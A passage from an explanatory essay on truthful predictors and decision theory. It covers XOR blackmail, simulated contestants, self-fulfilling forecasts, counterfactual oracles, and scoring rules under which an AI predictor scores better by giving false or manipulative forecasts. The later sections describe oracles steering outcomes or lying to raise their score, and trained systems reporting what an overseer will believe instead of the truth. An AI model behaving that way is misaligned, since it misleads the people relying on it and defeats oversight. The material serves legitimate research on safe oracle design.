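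If the probability of termites is *t*, someone who would pay loses *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average, and someone who would refuse loses *t* × $1,000,000. Being willing to pay therefore costs an extra (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average.

In the original version, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the victim is an AI that trades shares. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher demands $100 million by the same method. An AI that would pay loses 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

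Knowing herself better wouldn't stop the evidential homeowner from paying. If she knows she will pay, she can infer from the letter that she has no termites, so paying might seem pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she will pay anyway, because refusing would still be a sign of termites. She avoids paying only if she is so certain of refusing that she can't consider what paying would indicate.

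A causal reasoner refuses, because her choice has no effect on the termites. Someone who follows functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also refuses. She asks what would be different if her decision procedure gave a different answer, including what others would have predicted about her. A different answer would change whether the predictor writes, but not whether there are termites.

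The letter implies two conditionals, "if you pay, you have no termites" and "if you refuse, you have termites". Both are true as material conditionals, but one is false as a counterfactual. A house without termites would still have none if she refused to pay. The letter is also implicitly a prediction, because when the house has no termites, the letter is true exactly when *r*(letter) = "pay".

The predictor has exploited the homeowner who pays, but it is less clear that it has deceived her. She correctly believes that she has no termites, that her money isn't getting rid of any, and that the predictor wrote because it foresaw that she would pay. On the traditional definition, then, the predictor hasn't deceived her. On Sobel's definition it has, because "you have no termites" would have given her more information and saved her $1,000.

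A kinder predictor could use the same method for her benefit, replacing the $1,000 payment with installing a smoke alarm. An evidential reasoner with no termites would install one. The predictor would have said nothing false, but she would have installed the alarm for a reason unrelated to fires.

### An honest seller

Causal reasoners refuse to pay the termite predictor, but a different honest predictor can take their money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the customer knows all of this.

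Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains $3, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. An evidential reasoner keeps his dollar, but a causal reasoner thinks as follows:

1. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be my probabilities that she expected me to buy Box 1 or Box 2, and *p*₀ my probability that she expected me to buy neither. These add up to 1.
2. Box 1 contains money unless she expected me to buy it, so the probability that it does is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For Box 2, it is *p*₀ + *p*₁.
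3. Together these come to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1. At least one box is therefore at least 50% likely to contain money.
4. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 and costs $1, so I should buy it.

Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty, because his own choice is evidence of what she predicted. He could have foreseen this change of mind, but under causal decision theory he can't take it into account while choosing.

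The seller can also make him lose money for certain. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. He knows that otherwise he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. If he had turned down both offers, he would have lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the seller doesn't need to predict very well. If she is right 51% of the time, she can still profit by putting more than $2 but less than about $2.04 in the boxes, instead of $3. A perfect predictor would never lose more than the cost of the empty box it sold.

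The buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But causal decision theory never requires him to toss one, and the seller could empty both boxes if she saw him do it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising repair, in which he considers several sets of probabilities and judges each box by the worst of them. He would then buy neither box but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

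### Is the speaker or the hearer at fault?

Yudkowsky and Soares blame the homeowner's decision theory for her loss. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* disagrees, arguing that blackmail is essentially a violent attack. The commenter says attackers could single out followers of any theory, so losing to them doesn't show the theory is bad. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, likewise accepts that irrational people sometimes end up richer. He thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are an example.

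Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would prove nothing if a mind reader punished people simply for following a certain theory. But they consider a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what people would do in it, not on how they decide. The termite predictor seems to meet this standard, because it writes to anyone without termites who would pay, whatever their reasons. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that their buyer loses money voluntarily, since he could keep his dollar.

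Other evidence suggests that the evidential homeowner's mistake doesn't depend on a blackmailer. David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail supports this charge. They offer a case they consider stronger because it has no exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 90% likely to be green if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too, and the kidnappers then erase his memory of the round.

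If John is someone who pays, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence that the coin landed tails. Evidential decision theory recommends paying for this reassurance, although the kidnappers will torture him in the same cases whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument depends on disputed views about how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in. But if the argument works, someone can make the homeowner's mistake even when no one sends a letter.

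So it seems fair to blame evidential decision theory for the $1,000. That doesn't excuse the predictor, which knew about the mistake and wrote only when it would profit or had nothing to lose. A better adviser would have corrected the mistake, or at least told her she had no termites. The seller's position is slightly better, because people don't usually expect a seller to give them advice. But she too is selling something she thinks is worth less than its price, and the buyer will agree with her a moment later.

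Functional decision theory isn't a complete answer for the hearer, either. She has to ask what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives, and that supposition may be logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions.

They also describe a blackmailer who tells the truth about what would happen if her victim didn't pay. She has a program that will publish a secret, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it starts. She starts it only if she foresees that the victim will pay, and then tells him what she has done.

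"If you don't pay, you will lose $1,000,000" is now true on every ordinary reading. The blackmailer has accurately told the victim what each option would bring, as an honest adviser should. Causal and evidential reasoners both pay, because paying at that point saves them $999,000. Someone who follows functional decision theory refuses, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would never have started the program.

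It would be odd to call this blackmailer dishonest. Her victim understands his situation perfectly, and she wronged him by putting him in it. A predictor can therefore be completely honest about a person's options and still leave that person worse off than if it had never got involved. To decide whether to welcome a truthful predictor, a person also needs to know what it wants and what it has done to make its statements true.

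### Choosing when to speak

The termite predictor makes its money by choosing whom to write to. It explains in the letter how it chooses, so the homeowner knows why she got one. If it had kept that rule secret, its choice of when to write could have deceived her.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 houses in a town have termites, and the predictor wants a homeowner to buy an expensive treatment that she doesn't need. It truthfully tells her about 20 houses that have termites and never mentions one that doesn't. She may well conclude that most of the town is infested. That conclusion would be sensible if the predictor had picked the houses at random, because the chance of picking only infested houses would be tiny if most of the town were free of termites.

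The predictor has deceived her without lying. She relied on the reports to judge the other houses, so its silence misled her as well as leaving her ignorant. An omniscient speaker can deceive people this way about almost any subject, because it always has plenty of true statements to choose from.

The predictor could avoid deceiving her by picking houses at random, or by telling her how it picks them. If it says "I only tell you about houses with termites", she can work out that 20 reports show only that at least 20 houses have termites.

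Here too, the predictor can reveal information by staying silent. If the homeowner knows that the termite predictor has considered her case and that she would pay, she can infer from the lack of a letter that she has termites.

### Does a predictor have to lie in order to predict?

So far, the predictor has said only true things to the people it was dealing with. The forum post *Omega lies* argues that the predictor, Omega, may first have lied to a simulated person. Omega could predict a contestant's choice by simulating her and seeing what the simulated contestant does. It then has to tell the simulated contestant what it will tell the real one, including "I have already made my decision". But this isn't true yet, because Omega is running the simulation to help it decide.

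The post gives a worse example from a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega tells you so and asks you for some money. If it lands heads, Omega gives you a much larger sum, but only if you would have paid had it landed tails. So when the coin lands heads, Omega has to simulate you and tell the simulation that the coin landed tails to find out whether you would have paid.

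The same problem would arise for the termite predictor. Suppose a house has termites, and the predictor shows the letter to a simulated copy of its owner. If the copy pays, neither statement in the letter is true of her, so the letter she read is false. The predictor then doesn't send the letter to the real owner. It keeps its perfect record with real people by showing false letters to simulated ones.

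The simplest solution commenters on the post suggest is for Omega to predict people without simulating them. One commenter wrote a short program that does a lot of pointless arithmetic and then always returns 42. A programmer can predict its output without doing the arithmetic. Another commenter objected that people use so much of their minds in Newcomb's problem that predicting them perfectly would require running something equivalent to the person.

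In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) agrees with this objection for predictors that are part of the physical world. He argues that such a predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail to predict their choices with 99.99% accuracy. A contestant's choice might depend on whether she recalls a certain memory, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal also assumes that consciousness depends on how a mind functions, not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulated contestant is conscious, so the predictor can lie to her.

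But Neal excludes omniscient beings that can see the future directly. Such a being doesn't need to run any tests, because it already knows how the contestant would react to each message. *Omega lies* replies that Omega is still working out how the contestant would react to false information that they trusted. This is true, but supposing that you tell someone something false is not the same as telling them. The charge therefore applies to a very good predicting machine, but not to a being that sees the future directly.

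Another reply is that Omega's words are true inside the simulation, because Omega is talking about the simulated coin, which did land tails. This works quite well for the coin, although the simulated person will still wrongly think she is the real one. It works less well for "I have already predicted your choice". To make this true, Omega would first have to predict what the simulated contestant would do. If it did that with another simulation, the contestant in that simulation would hear the same words, and Omega would have to predict her choice too. Omega would need endless simulations unless it could predict one of the contestants' choices in some other way.

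### "You may be the simulation"

Omega could also admit what it is doing by telling the contestant that she is either a simulation it is running to see how she responds or the real contestant, whose response it has already predicted. This is true whether the simulation or the real contestant hears it. Omega can't tell her which one she is, because a simulation that knew what it was would no longer serve its purpose (Treutlein 2017, *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*).

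This wording changes the problem for a causal reasoner, although the commenter who suggested it thought it left the problem essentially unchanged. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the real contestant or the simulated one, and cares only about how much money the real one gets. If she is simulated, her choice causes Omega to fill the closed box or leave it empty. Neal sets out what the real contestant gets in each case.

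| | She is real, and the simulation took one box | She is real, and the simulation took both | She is simulated, and the real contestant will take one box | She is simulated, and the real contestant will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

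Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, whatever the other contestant does. On average, she gains

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

So causal decision theory now recommends taking only the closed box. If Omega had told her "I have already made my decision", and she had believed it, she would have been sure that she was real and taken both boxes. The odds that she is simulated don't have to be even. If that probability is *s*, she should take one box whenever *s* × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − *s*) × $1,000, which is true if *s* is more than 1 in 1,001.

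The result depends on what she would care about if she were simulated. If a simulated contestant cares nothing about the real one, only the first two columns matter, and causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the simulated contestant would have nearly the same thoughts as the real one and could never be sure which one she was. One commenter on *Omega lies* worried that someone who hears she may be a simulation might stop thinking about money and try to keep Omega from getting its answer, since Omega would probably switch her off once it had one.

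The number of simulations also matters. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and goes by the majority. If the contestant is sure that every other version of her will take one box, her choice can't change the majority if she is simulated. She has a one in four chance of being real, so she would gain $250 on average by taking both. But if every version reasoned like this, they would all take both, and the closed box would be empty. Neal finds that the best policy is for each version to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns the real contestant an average of eight cents more than the million.

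Treutlein suggests that this kind of uncertainty changes the answers decision theories give in many problems with predictors. It might even protect the homeowner who follows evidential decision theory from the termite letter, if the predictor shows the letter to one simulated copy of each of the 1,000 homeowners before writing to anyone and says in the letter that the reader may be a copy.

- If they would all pay, there are 1,900 readers, made up of 1,000 copies and the 900 real homeowners without termites. Only 100 of these readers, or about 5%, have infested houses.
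- If they would all refuse, there are 1,100 readers, made up of 1,000 copies and the 100 real homeowners with termites. Of these readers, 200, or about 18%, have infested houses.

If the homeowner thinks she is equally likely to be any of these readers, paying is still good news, and she will probably pay. But she could instead reason that at least one version of her was going to read the letter whether or not she had termites, so reading it gives her no evidence about them. She then puts the probability of termites at 10% whether or not she pays, so she refuses. Philosophers disagree about which way of counting is right.

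In Newcomb's problem, the honest wording makes the causal reasoner much richer. Omega knew she was real and kept this from her, because it could have told her only by also telling the simulation that it was real, which would have been a lie. She and the simulation would then have taken both boxes, and she would have left with $1,000. Like the drivers in the game of Chicken, she has good reason to agree to the secrecy in advance.

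An omniscient predictor that has never simulated anyone could truthfully say the same words, "Either I am simulating you, or you are real and I have predicted your choice," because the second half is true. A causal reasoner who hears this may suspect that she is a simulation, take only the closed box and find $1,000,000 in it. The predictor would have steered her to the better result without lying, but it would have done so by making her take seriously a possibility it knew was false.

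## Who picks among predictions that would all come true

A founder asks a predictor how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. Her chance of success will be 10% if the predictor announces 10%, 80% if it announces 80%, and 90% if it announces 90%. Heitzig (2026) uses this example in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* to ask which number the predictor should give.

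A rule against false predictions can't determine which of the three numbers the predictor tells her, because each would be true once she heard it. But the numbers leave her with very different prospects, and the predictor chooses which one she hears.

An omniscient predictor would say "you will succeed" or "you will fail" instead of giving a percentage, but it would still have to choose between these predictions if whichever one it made would come true.

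### Should it pick the best one?

The obvious answer is 90%. That prediction would come true, the founder wants to succeed, and it would be hard to forgive a friend who knew all this and told her 10%. The predictor can't avoid influencing her by giving one of the lower numbers, because those would influence her just as much. Oesterheld and colleagues would prefer that AI predictors not think about influencing the world at all, but failing that, they want them to choose good fixed points over bad ones.

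Heitzig objects that the founder asked only for a probability. Her question didn't specify which future the predictor should give her, so it would have to choose one on its own grounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, have a similar worry about questions where an oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. They say the oracle is then determining the outcome more than describing it, and that these are the worst questions to ask it.

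The objection is weak against a predictor we know to be kind, but much stronger against one whose aims nobody has checked. Whichever number it picks will come true, so it could make the founders it likes succeed and the others fail, and nobody could catch it in a false prediction.

It is also unclear whose interests should count. The founder would presumably agree in advance to an adviser that always gave her the true answer that was best for her, much as the drivers in Chicken would agree to the mediator's secrecy, but a rival company that lost its customers as a result would not agree to it.

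The predictor could tell her, "10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if I announced it by itself." This is more candid, but the announcement would also affect her, and she may well lose the confidence that would have made 90% come true.

### Reporting a set

Heitzig wants to take away the predictor's choice without taking away its influence, since people consult predictors in order to be influenced by what they learn. His proposal works as follows:

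1. The predictor reports a set of chances instead of a single number. The set might be "10% or 90%", or everything from 10% to 40%.
2. Every narrower reading of the set has to stay correct. Someone who hears "10% or 90%" may settle on 90% and act as if that had been the whole answer. Whatever part of the set she settles on, her resulting chance of success must belong to the set.
3. The set can't include idle values. Each number in it must be the chance that some reading would bring about.
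4. Of all the sets that meet these conditions, the predictor reports the smallest.

Let *f*(*C*) be her chance of success after the predictor reports the set *C*. The second and third conditions together require that

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ is a subset of *C* }.

A simpler rule would require only that *f*(*C*) belong to *C*. But "10%" and "90%" both satisfy that rule, and neither contains a smaller set that does, so the predictor would still have to choose between them. "Anything from 0% to 100%" would also always satisfy it.

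The stricter rule has a unique smallest answer because of a theorem named after Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski. Let *F*(*C*) be the set of all the chances that the readings of *C* would bring about. A larger *C* has more readings, so enlarging *C* can never remove anything from *F*(*C*). This is all the proof needs:

1. Call a set *safe* if *F*(*C*) lies inside *C*, and let *L* be the set of numbers that all safe sets share.
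2. *L* lies inside every safe set *C*, so *F*(*L*) lies inside *F*(*C*), which lies inside *C*. Since this holds for every safe set, *F*(*L*) lies inside *L*, and *L* is itself safe.
3. Then *F*(*F*(*L*)) lies inside *F*(*L*), so *F*(*L*) is also safe and must contain *L*.
4. *L* and *F*(*L*) therefore contain each other, which makes them equal. Any other set that meets the conditions is safe, so it contains *L*.

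Unlike the 1954 theorems about public forecasts, this argument works for any reaction, even one that jumps, and it identifies one particular answer.

The predictor can find the answer by starting with the founder's chance if it declines to answer, which is 40% in Heitzig's made-up example. Announcing 40% would lower her chance to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and announcing "31% or 40%" would make it 27%. The predictor adds these results to the set and repeats the process with all the new readings. The values fall towards 10% and never get near 80% or 90%. Heitzig's final set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, and some separate values up to 40%.

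If the predictor may report only an unbroken range, the answer is "between 10% and 40%". Heitzig proves that, under fairly mild conditions, such a range always runs from the chance if the predictor stays silent to the number someone would reach by announcing each result in turn. He also offers a wider version that must include every single-number prediction that would come true, which for the founder is "between 10% and 90%".

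### What the set does to the founder

In Heitzig's model, the founder reacts to the middle of the range, and a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chance back towards 40%. If *w* is the width of the range and *g* is what her chance would be if the predictor announced only its midpoint, then after hearing the range her chance is

(1 − 0.6*w*) × *g* + 0.6*w* × 0.4.

| What she hears | Her chance of success |
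|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| "10%" | 10% |
| "80%" | 80% |
| "90%" | 90% |
| "Between 10% and 40%" | 22% |
| "Between 10% and 90%" | 41% |

The smallest range is true however she reads it, but hearing it nearly halves her chance of success. A predictor that cared about her would do better to say nothing, and much better to say "90%". Heitzig is only trying to stop the predictor from using its discretion for its own purposes, not to help her. But if the predictor is benevolent, this neutrality leaves her much worse off.

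The rule may also involve more choice than it seems to. Heitzig counts the empty set as one of the readings and interprets it as a refusal to answer, so every acceptable set has to include the founder's chance after silence. It is odd to require an answer to be right about someone who never received one, but this requirement rules out "90%" as an answer on its own. If silence didn't count as a reading, "10%", "80%" and "90%" would each pass again, and the predictor would have to choose among them.

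Someone also has to choose between the smallest set and the wider version, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. Designers can at least make that choice before they know who will ask what, whereas an omniscient predictor would already know everyone it would help or harm by adopting either rule.

Suppose a contestant choosing between two boxes would take Box A if the predictor said nothing, but does whatever it says she will do. Under the rule, the smallest acceptable set contains only A, so the predictor tells her "you will take A", even if Box B is better. If she is a contrarian, the set contains both boxes, and the predictor can tell her only that she will take A or B. The rule always produces a true answer, but it can't steer either contestant to B.

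### What if nobody read the answer?

Another way to avoid the choice is to ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer. There is then only one situation to describe, and the predictor can't bring about any result by describing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a "counterfactual oracle" to answer such questions:

1. People ask the oracle about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
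2. The oracle writes down an answer. Occasionally, and at random, a device hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the device hides it, an automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.
4. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down without a reward, and only then read its answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if the answer goes unread. Manipulating readers cannot increase its reward, however clever it is.

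Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody read. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The prediction would have had to be 10.5 to come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

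Heitzig objects to this approach because the founder *does* read the answer. The oracle would tell her 40%, and her chance would then be 31%. The oracle could avoid saying anything false by adding "if nobody had read this", but she would still have to work out her actual chance for herself.

The approach makes more sense for warnings. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A driver about to crash would like to hear "if I had said nothing, you would have crashed", which is still true if hearing it saves him. The paper also describes an oracle whose answers are hidden only in the model it plans with, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

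Researchers working on "Scientist AI", a proposed system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own, have recommended both approaches. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking such a system what would happen if its output had no influence on the world, and having a second copy judge whether showing people the answer would be harmful. It also points out that if the supposition contradicts what the system has learned, the probability is undefined and any answer could count as valid. An omniscient predictor knows for certain that the founder will read its answer, so it would have to treat "nobody reads this" as a counterfactual.

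Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with the effects of announcing a prediction directly. They require an announced probability *q* to satisfy

*q* = *Q*(event | do(announce *q*)),

where *Q* is the predictor's estimate. The "do" means that the predictor treats the announcement as a change someone makes to the world, and not as a clue about what led to it. If several values of *q* pass, the predictor doesn't choose between them. A separate program does, using written criteria that people can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower risk of harm. If no value passes, the program can pick one that comes close.

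Heitzig offers his smallest set as a criterion for this step. The founder would probably be better off with a rule for choosing less harmful answers, since it might get her the 90%. But somebody would have to decide what counts as harm and to whom.

### Does a reward for accuracy make a predictor honest?

It is tempting to think that a predictor will be honest if we reward it only for being right. This works well for forecasts that don't affect anything. Suppose we charge a predictor that announces a probability *p* a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If the real chance is *q*, the average penalty is

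*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Suppose that the forecast *p* affects the event, so that its real chance is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Only a forecast of 60% matches the real chance. But substituting this chance into the formula gives an average penalty of 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so the predictor does best by announcing the highest probability it can.

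| Announced chance | Actual chance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The predictor claims to be certain even though it knows there is a 20% chance it is wrong. The false claim makes the event easier to predict, with a chance of 80% instead of 60%, and this lowers the predictor's penalty by more than the error raises it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one correct forecast where the predictor scores better by announcing an incorrect one. They also show that if the reaction varies smoothly with the forecast and we draw it at random from a suitably broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is incorrect with probability 1. This second result excludes forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

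The maximum error of the best-scoring forecast depends on the number of possible outcomes. If there are two, and the forecast has limited influence over them, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

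They also simulated predictors facing five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen reaction to the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of about 0.076. They conclude that errors of more than 5–10% were common. The reactions were simple and linear, so these figures are only a rough guide to how large the errors would be in other settings.

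A predictor limited to correct forecasts would still prefer some to others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that proper scoring rules favour the most extreme ones. In the founder's case, the average penalty would be 0.09 for announcing 10% or 90% and 0.16 for announcing 80%, so the predictor would never tell her 80% and would have no preference between 10% and 90%.

If false forecasts were also allowed, the predictor would score even better by telling her that she was certain to fail or certain to succeed. With Heitzig's numbers, either forecast would be wrong only 5% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.05. Again, the predictor would have no reason based on its score to prefer her success.

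An omniscient predictor that makes unconditional predictions has less reason to lie. If "you will succeed" and "you will fail" would each come true once spoken, both get a perfect score. A reward for accuracy would keep such a predictor honest whenever it could say something true, but wouldn't make it choose the prediction that is better for the person hearing it.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead training predictors by repeatedly revising their forecasts, much as the newspaper corrected its forecast of a bank run. This way, the predictors never compare the results of different announcements. Under suitable conditions, the revisions lead to a correct forecast. Nobody chooses the founder's future, but she might still get the 10% because of where the training happened to start.

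### Nobody checks the option you didn't take

A predictor that tells people what each option would bring has a different way to cheat. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a company can launch product A, which has a 50% chance of success, or product B, which has a 25% chance. It asks a predictor for both chances and launches the product with the higher reported chance. It then pays the predictor using another strictly proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened.

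| Reported chance for A | Reported chance for B | Product launched | Predictor's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.56 |

B will probably fail, which makes it easier to predict than A, so the predictor scores better if the company launches B. The predictor lies about A to get the company to choose B, and the company never discovers the lie because it never launches A.

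Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring formula can't solve this if the company always takes the option that looks best and the formula treats all outcomes alike. The basic reason, given in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), is that the company makes only one decision, so it can observe a result for only one option.

The company is in a worse position than the contestant whose predictor told her she would get nothing from a box that held $100. Someone could expose that trick by opening the box afterwards, but the company can't go back and launch the other product under the same conditions.

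One remedy, from Yiling Chen and colleagues, is for the company to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested. It might launch the better-looking product 99% of the time, and multiply the predictor's score by 100 when it launches the other. The predictor then gains nothing by making one product look worse. But the company must sometimes launch a product it expects to fail, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) notes that such small probabilities make the rewards vary greatly. In medicine, it would be hard to persuade a patient to accept a 1% chance of the wrong operation so that her surgeon's adviser has no reason to mislead.

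Wang and Pfeiffer's solution is to score experts against something other than the final result. This requires the company to have some rough, independent evidence about each product, which it keeps secret and asks the experts to predict. It can then score the experts whichever product it launches, so it can always launch the one that looks best.

A simpler solution is to ask for a recommendation and pay the predictor a share of the proceeds. According to Hudson, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that this leads to the best choice. If the predictor earns $1 for a success, recommending A brings it 50 cents on average and recommending B only 25 cents, so its interests match the company's. Hudson points out that the company has to put a number on how much it values each outcome, and that it may also want to know the probabilities.

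Hudson prefers to use two or more predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. A product that is easier to predict then raises everybody's score equally, so no predictor gains by steering the company towards it. For each product, the company believes the more favourable report. Suppose one of two predictors reports 20% for A and the other truthfully reports 50%. The company launches A, and the liar averages about 0.22 less than its rival. If both lied, either could gain the same amount by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company picks the best option and receives a truthful report about it. His main results assume that all the predictors know the real probabilities, which omniscient predictors do.

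Some advice can be checked even if nobody follows it. For example, the weather shows whether "take an umbrella" was good advice, even for someone who left hers at home. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves that an adviser can be scored for its advice in cases like this, where the advice doesn't affect the result or whether anyone observes it. The proof fails when people always follow the advice and see only what happens to the option they took.

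### Questions that nobody can check

People can't check the answers to some questions. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI system to report what it believes about these questions "eliciting latent knowledge". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, and a truthful answer as one that is correct. For an omniscient system, the two are always the same. The paper proves that no training method relying only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

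Suppose a software engineer trains a system to judge whether programs contain bugs, using programs that she can judge perfectly. The system could learn to report whether a program has a bug, or to report whether the engineer would *think* it has one. During training, the two policies give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only later, when a program has a bug too subtle for her to notice. The first policy would then report a bug, while the second would report that the program was fine.

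If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, the system will earn the highest reward by repeating them. Honest answers are then no longer the best policy, even in training.

The main theorem shows only that training may produce the wrong kind of system, and it assumes that training doesn't favor one system over another when both perform equally well. Someone who could look inside the system and see what it believed might be able to tell the wrong kind from the right kind.

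Bengio and colleagues try to reduce the problem by making their predictor state the claims it relies on in ordinary language and assign a probability to each. They also train it to distinguish "this is true" from "someone said this". This should make it harder for the predictor to give an answer that merely sounds right, because its stated reasons have to fit together. But they admit they haven't fully solved the problem, since a system could still have beliefs it can't put into words. Friedl and colleagues say their own results also apply to such systems.

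This should also worry the game show contestant whose predictor has never been wrong. Its record consists of claims that somebody could check, such as which box a person would take or what the box contained. A predictor that told people whatever they would judge to be true could have the same record. If the contestant asks what would have happened had she chosen differently, and nobody can find out, she can't tell from the record whether the predictor is reporting what it knows or what she will believe.
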